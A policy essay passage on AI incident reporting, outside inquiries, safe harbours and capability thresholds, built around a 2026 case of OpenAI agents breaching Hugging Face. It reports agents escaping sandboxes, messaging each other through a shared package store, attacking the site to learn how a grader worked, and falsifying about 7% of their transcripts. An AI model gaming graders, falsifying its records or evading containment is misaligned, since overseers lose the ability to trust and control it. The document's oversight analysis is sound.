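| Specify which data developers must keep | Investigations without records | Logs expose private data, or agents alter them |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | Silence out of fear of penalties | Companies avoid paying for harm |
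| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Repairs that address only the visible failure | Notices are too vague to use |

The recommendations on near misses and unreleased models would do the most to fill gaps in the official record of incidents. Under the state laws, an agent's escape from a sandbox during a test can go officially unrecorded if nobody is hurt and the company sees no deception.

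A wider reporting duty needs a clear trigger. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, suggests that Congress ask developers how often a model has escaped a sandbox, entered a system without permission, obtained credentials nobody issued to it, disabled monitoring or changed its own permissions. This list would also work as a legal definition of what must be reported. Companies can identify these acts from logs, so they would not have to decide whether a model meant to deceive anyone before knowing whether to report.

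Regulators would also have to decide what counts as one event, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. In July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on one board, which could count as one near miss or 1,200. Requiring one report per cause, including the number of agents involved, would keep the company that monitors most closely from looking the worst.

Covino and colleagues propose verifiable identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure, to help attribute attacks. An agent that has escaped its sandbox might not carry an identifier, but a defender could treat agents without one with more suspicion. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing reporting processes don't provide enough to understand incidents with agents, and that investigators need details such as the user's prompts. Keeping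 customers' prompts raises privacy concerns, but these concerns are weaker in a laboratory, where staff or contractors write most of the prompts.

When a company reports an incident, and to whom, also matters. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its own investigation first. A law could require a short first report to a named office and a fuller one later.

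### One near miss from detection to lesson

Suppose such a law had been in force in May 2026. By May 26, a team at OpenAI had noticed that agents in training were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet. The law would have treated this as a near miss, whatever the agents intended and even though the model was still in training. With a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to report it by May 29. It would also have had to keep the messages, the agents' records, the tasks and a copy of the model as it was at the time.

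Investigators would then look for the cause. METR and Redwood Research later took four weeks from agreeing on an inquiry to publishing it. At that pace, an inquiry into the May events would have ended on June 26, 15 days before the agents entered Hugging Face.

It might have found, as Greenblatt and two colleagues did about July, that the agents communicated through a shared store of software packages that was not designed to keep its users apart, and that the agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task. OpenAI would then have to submit a plan, perhaps to give each agent a separate store and withdraw the impossible tasks, and show the regulator that the repair worked. A regulator who asked for the logs from the first day after the repair could have noticed if agents soon had a new message board, as they did in July.

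Finally, the regulator would send other developers a short notice, without naming OpenAI, telling them to check whether agents in separate sandboxes can write to anything that other agents can read. The notice would have been useful because other companies' agents have also improvised message boards in incidents. A channel for such notices may already exist. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share vulnerabilities and threats, but notes that details of its use are unclear.

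The first step, filing a report, is the weakest. OpenAI's on-call staff knew about a message board in June and let the test continue, so they might not have reported it. A list of reportable acts would leave staff less to judge, though someone would still have to consult it.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour would make companies less afraid to report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, and punishing those that misreport negligently or deliberately. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and Bullock warn against safe harbours that limit ordinary tort liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes. They call these "a risky bet" while nobody knows how large the risks are or has found robust ways to reduce them.

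The two positions concern different protections and are largely compatible. A law could stop a regulator from fining a developer because of its own prompt report and still let Hugging Face sue for its losses, much as aviation's reporting system protects pilots from penalties for some violations but not for accidents. It is harder to decide whether Hugging Face should be able to use the report in court. If it could, the developer's lawyers would put as little as possible in the report, but without it Hugging Face might lose the best evidence of what happened. GovAI recommends pilot programmes, which makes sense because nobody has measured how much more candid a given protection makes developers.

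The LawAI comments also recommend protecting employees who disclose risks to public safety even when no one has broken a law or company policy. This protection would have mattered in May, when the near miss broke no obvious reporting rule.

### The outside inquiry at OpenAI

The closest thing so far to an independent investigation of an AI incident is the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR had just described what it thought such an inquiry would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The table compares those requirements with the terms at OpenAI and the terms METR later agreed with Anthropic. A dash marks terms that Anthropic's announcement does not specify.

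| | METR's standard | Inquiry at OpenAI | Agreement with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site | Eight weeks, extendable |
| Models | Ability to run all those involved | No access to the main model | — |
| Records | Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts and the main message board | Transcripts, including some from outside the incident period |
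| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Training | Searches of the training data | Out of scope | — |

The inquiry revised the earlier account of the agents' motives. They had worked out how to generate the test's answers within hours, so they did not need to steal them. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked, because they wrongly believed it would check their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. One agent acted as an organiser and, when active, sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board.

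Agents also learned to falsify their own transcripts to show a different command from the one that had run. About 7% of the transcripts contained such falsifications, though all those the investigators found were small experiments. This finding supports keeping logs where the agents they describe cannot change them, a rule few people would have proposed in July.

It is also relevant to whether California's law applied. The falsified records are better evidence of deception than anything that was public in July, although the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated grader. But the inquiry came out on August 26, three weeks after a report to California would have been due.

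OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions, on topics such as the agents' instructions, reasoning, collaboration and concealment. OpenAI itself added one of the seven, about whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The inquiry covered June 26 to July 13, but almost all the transcripts came from July 7 or later, which may be why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the shorter period. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. Most of the root causes that OpenAI reported fall within these excluded topics.

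The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They caught some of its errors and expected that they had missed others. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators reported that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they noted in the text. They also acknowledged that, while drafting, they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators.

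OpenAI did more than the original terms required. It had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and provided about a thousand more transcripts.

GovAI credits the year's voluntary investigations with concrete lessons but says their limited scope left important questions unanswered. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Arnold and Llerena objected in *The Guardian* that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the breach had done so with OpenAI's consent. The inquiry produced findings that OpenAI had no obvious reason to want, so other critics go too far when they deny that an inquiry is independent at all if the company can redact it and refuse the next one. But a company with something worse to hide could have refused to allow an inquiry.

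### From invited inquiries to a public investigator

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader, and it was useful before the inquiry began because the preparations uncovered Anthropic's fourth incident. METR does not appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026.

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal investigator, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, they propose that investigations open only on clear triggers, that the law shield some confidential information and that a single agency handle each case. CSET, Helen Toner's research centre at Georgetown, had earlier proposed an independent investigation agency alongside mandatory, voluntary and public reporting.

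As one of their safeguards, Arnold and Llerena would confine each investigation to the incident, but this could recreate the problem it is meant to solve. OpenAI's terms had the same limit and left out the training runs in May. A law could instead confine investigators to the causes of the incident, whenever they arose.

### Assessing the company

Regular assessment of a whole company is the main alternative to a check before each release. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that preventive rules should target the few companies that spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on frontier systems, rather than individual models. An assessor can then examine a company's internal models, monitoring and security together. This corrects the error of treating release as the moment when risk begins. At a panel on the year's containment failures, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold likewise called for greater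 visibility into internal deployments.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's company-wide risk report of August 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of the safeguards. Such a conclusion may not hold for the next model, so an assessor would have to repeat the assessment when capabilities change, as well as on fixed dates.

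The review also shows that an assessment can be weaker than it sounds. It relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions. A legal duty would have to include access to the underlying evidence.

### Triggers based on capability

A capability trigger imposes a duty when a model can do something dangerous, such as greatly speed up AI research, whether or not anyone can buy the model. It would cover a powerful internal model that a release trigger misses, and a small but capable model that falls below a computing threshold. The difficulty is deciding when a model has become capable enough to count.

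In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If METR, with extensive non-public data, can say only that a crossing is plausible, an official with a short summary will struggle to enforce the threshold.

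An early warning threshold has to be low enough to leave time for a response. In the worst case, a model crosses it just after an assessment, and nobody notices until the next one. If assessments are T months apart, new safeguards take P months to install and the ability doubles every d months, then:

Warning level = dangerous level × 2^(−(T + P)/d)

Suppose an ability doubles every four months and safeguards take three months to put in place. With assessments every three months, the warning level should be about 35% of the dangerous level. With assessments every six months, it should be about 21%. If the tests might also underestimate the ability by half, both figures have to be halved. Lower warning levels bring more false alarms, so companies have a reason to test more often and keep the level higher.

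### Rules with a date for review

Even a well-placed trigger can go out of date. In a report for Carnegie, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: acting too early can entrench a poor rule, while waiting leaves people exposed. A legislature can ease the dilemma by setting the aim in a statute, letting an agency write the details and requiring it to revise them on a schedule. This would correct priorities that stay in place after the evidence has changed, as Superfund's did.

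*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes regular cycles of standard-setting and review, and confidential reports on how far each developer has automated its own research. The reports are meant to keep reviewers from missing a sudden advance. If serious threats emerged anyway, the government could ask the courts to halt a model's development, internal deployment or external use.

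California's SB 53 already has a modest review clause. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. But the clause doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which was the one that mattered in July. Any changes the department recommends must also be adopted by the legislature.

Whether a rule continues or expires by default matters a great deal. A rule can outlive its purpose if it stays in force until repealed, but an automatic expiry date can end it just because the legislature was too busy to renew it. A review held just after a major incident may also focus on that incident.

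### Listing failures before they happen

Hazard analysis, which engineers use for aircraft and chemical plants, can be done before any incident occurs. Analysts go through a system part by part and ask how each could fail, what would follow and which control would stop it. Analysts examining OpenAI's tests this way might have asked what two isolated agents could both reach. The shared package store would have been an obvious answer, though the question is easier to think of in hindsight.

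For internal deployment, Covino and colleagues similarly ask which company systems would let a model influence the training or safety testing of a later model if it compromised them. No known incident has involved such a compromise, so a rule based on past incidents would not cover it.

Exercises can replace some of these guesses with observations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes two exercises from April and June 2025, a year before the breach, in which participants had to respond to a loss of control at a frontier AI laboratory. The institute concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do.

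Nobody can list every possible failure in advance. Anthropic admitted that its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. It has since added such tests and expects other gaps remain. Like a hastily written law, the new tests are therefore partly a response to the last incident.

The greater weakness is that people have to judge unobserved risks by opinion. Suppose analysts agree that a sandbox escape has a 10% chance each year of causing $10 million in damage, for an expected loss of $1 million. They also consider the risk that a model corrupts its successor's training, which would cause $10 billion in damage. An expert who puts the chance of this at one in 100,000 gets an expected loss of $100,000 and would deal with the escape first. Another who puts it at one in 100 gets $100 million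 and would deal with the corrupted training first. No record can show which expert is right. An agency can at least ask several experts separately, publish the range of their answers and look for cheap controls that make sense across the whole range.

### What these remedies cost

The volume of reports is a problem, but perhaps a smaller one than it seems. Anthropic's first scan of its 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, more than any agency could read. If companies filtered their own transcripts and submitted 30,000 near misses a year, an agency that spent half an hour on each would need about eight full-time staff. It could ask for immediate reports only when a model had reached an outside system or escaped its developer's control, and for periodic totals of the other near misses.

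Confidentiality is harder to deal with. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That is a fair concern for both competition and safety, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement. Attackers can also target outside investigators. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

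Agencies that set thresholds and choose which incidents to investigate also need discretion, and they may use it badly. They may favour large companies or know less than the people they regulate. The pool of experts is small. Of the people who worked on Carnegie's report about SB 53, one has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, one has joined Anthropic and another has joined OpenAI. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, seven times the US AI Safety Institute's budget for 2024. Publishing reasons for decisions, allowing appeals to a court and limiting moves between regulators and companies would all help, but an agency that cannot hire experts will still depend on outsiders.

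The burden on developers depends on their size. The inquiry at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing credit, less than half a percent of the cost of even a $100 million model. A small company could not absorb that as easily, which is a reason to scale duties with size, as the FRONTIER Act would. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the act would require every developer above a computing threshold to report incidents, but would require annual audits only of those with at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. For the largest companies, staff time may be the scarcer resource. Nine researchers answered METR's questions in August while OpenAI was still trying to work out what its agents had done.
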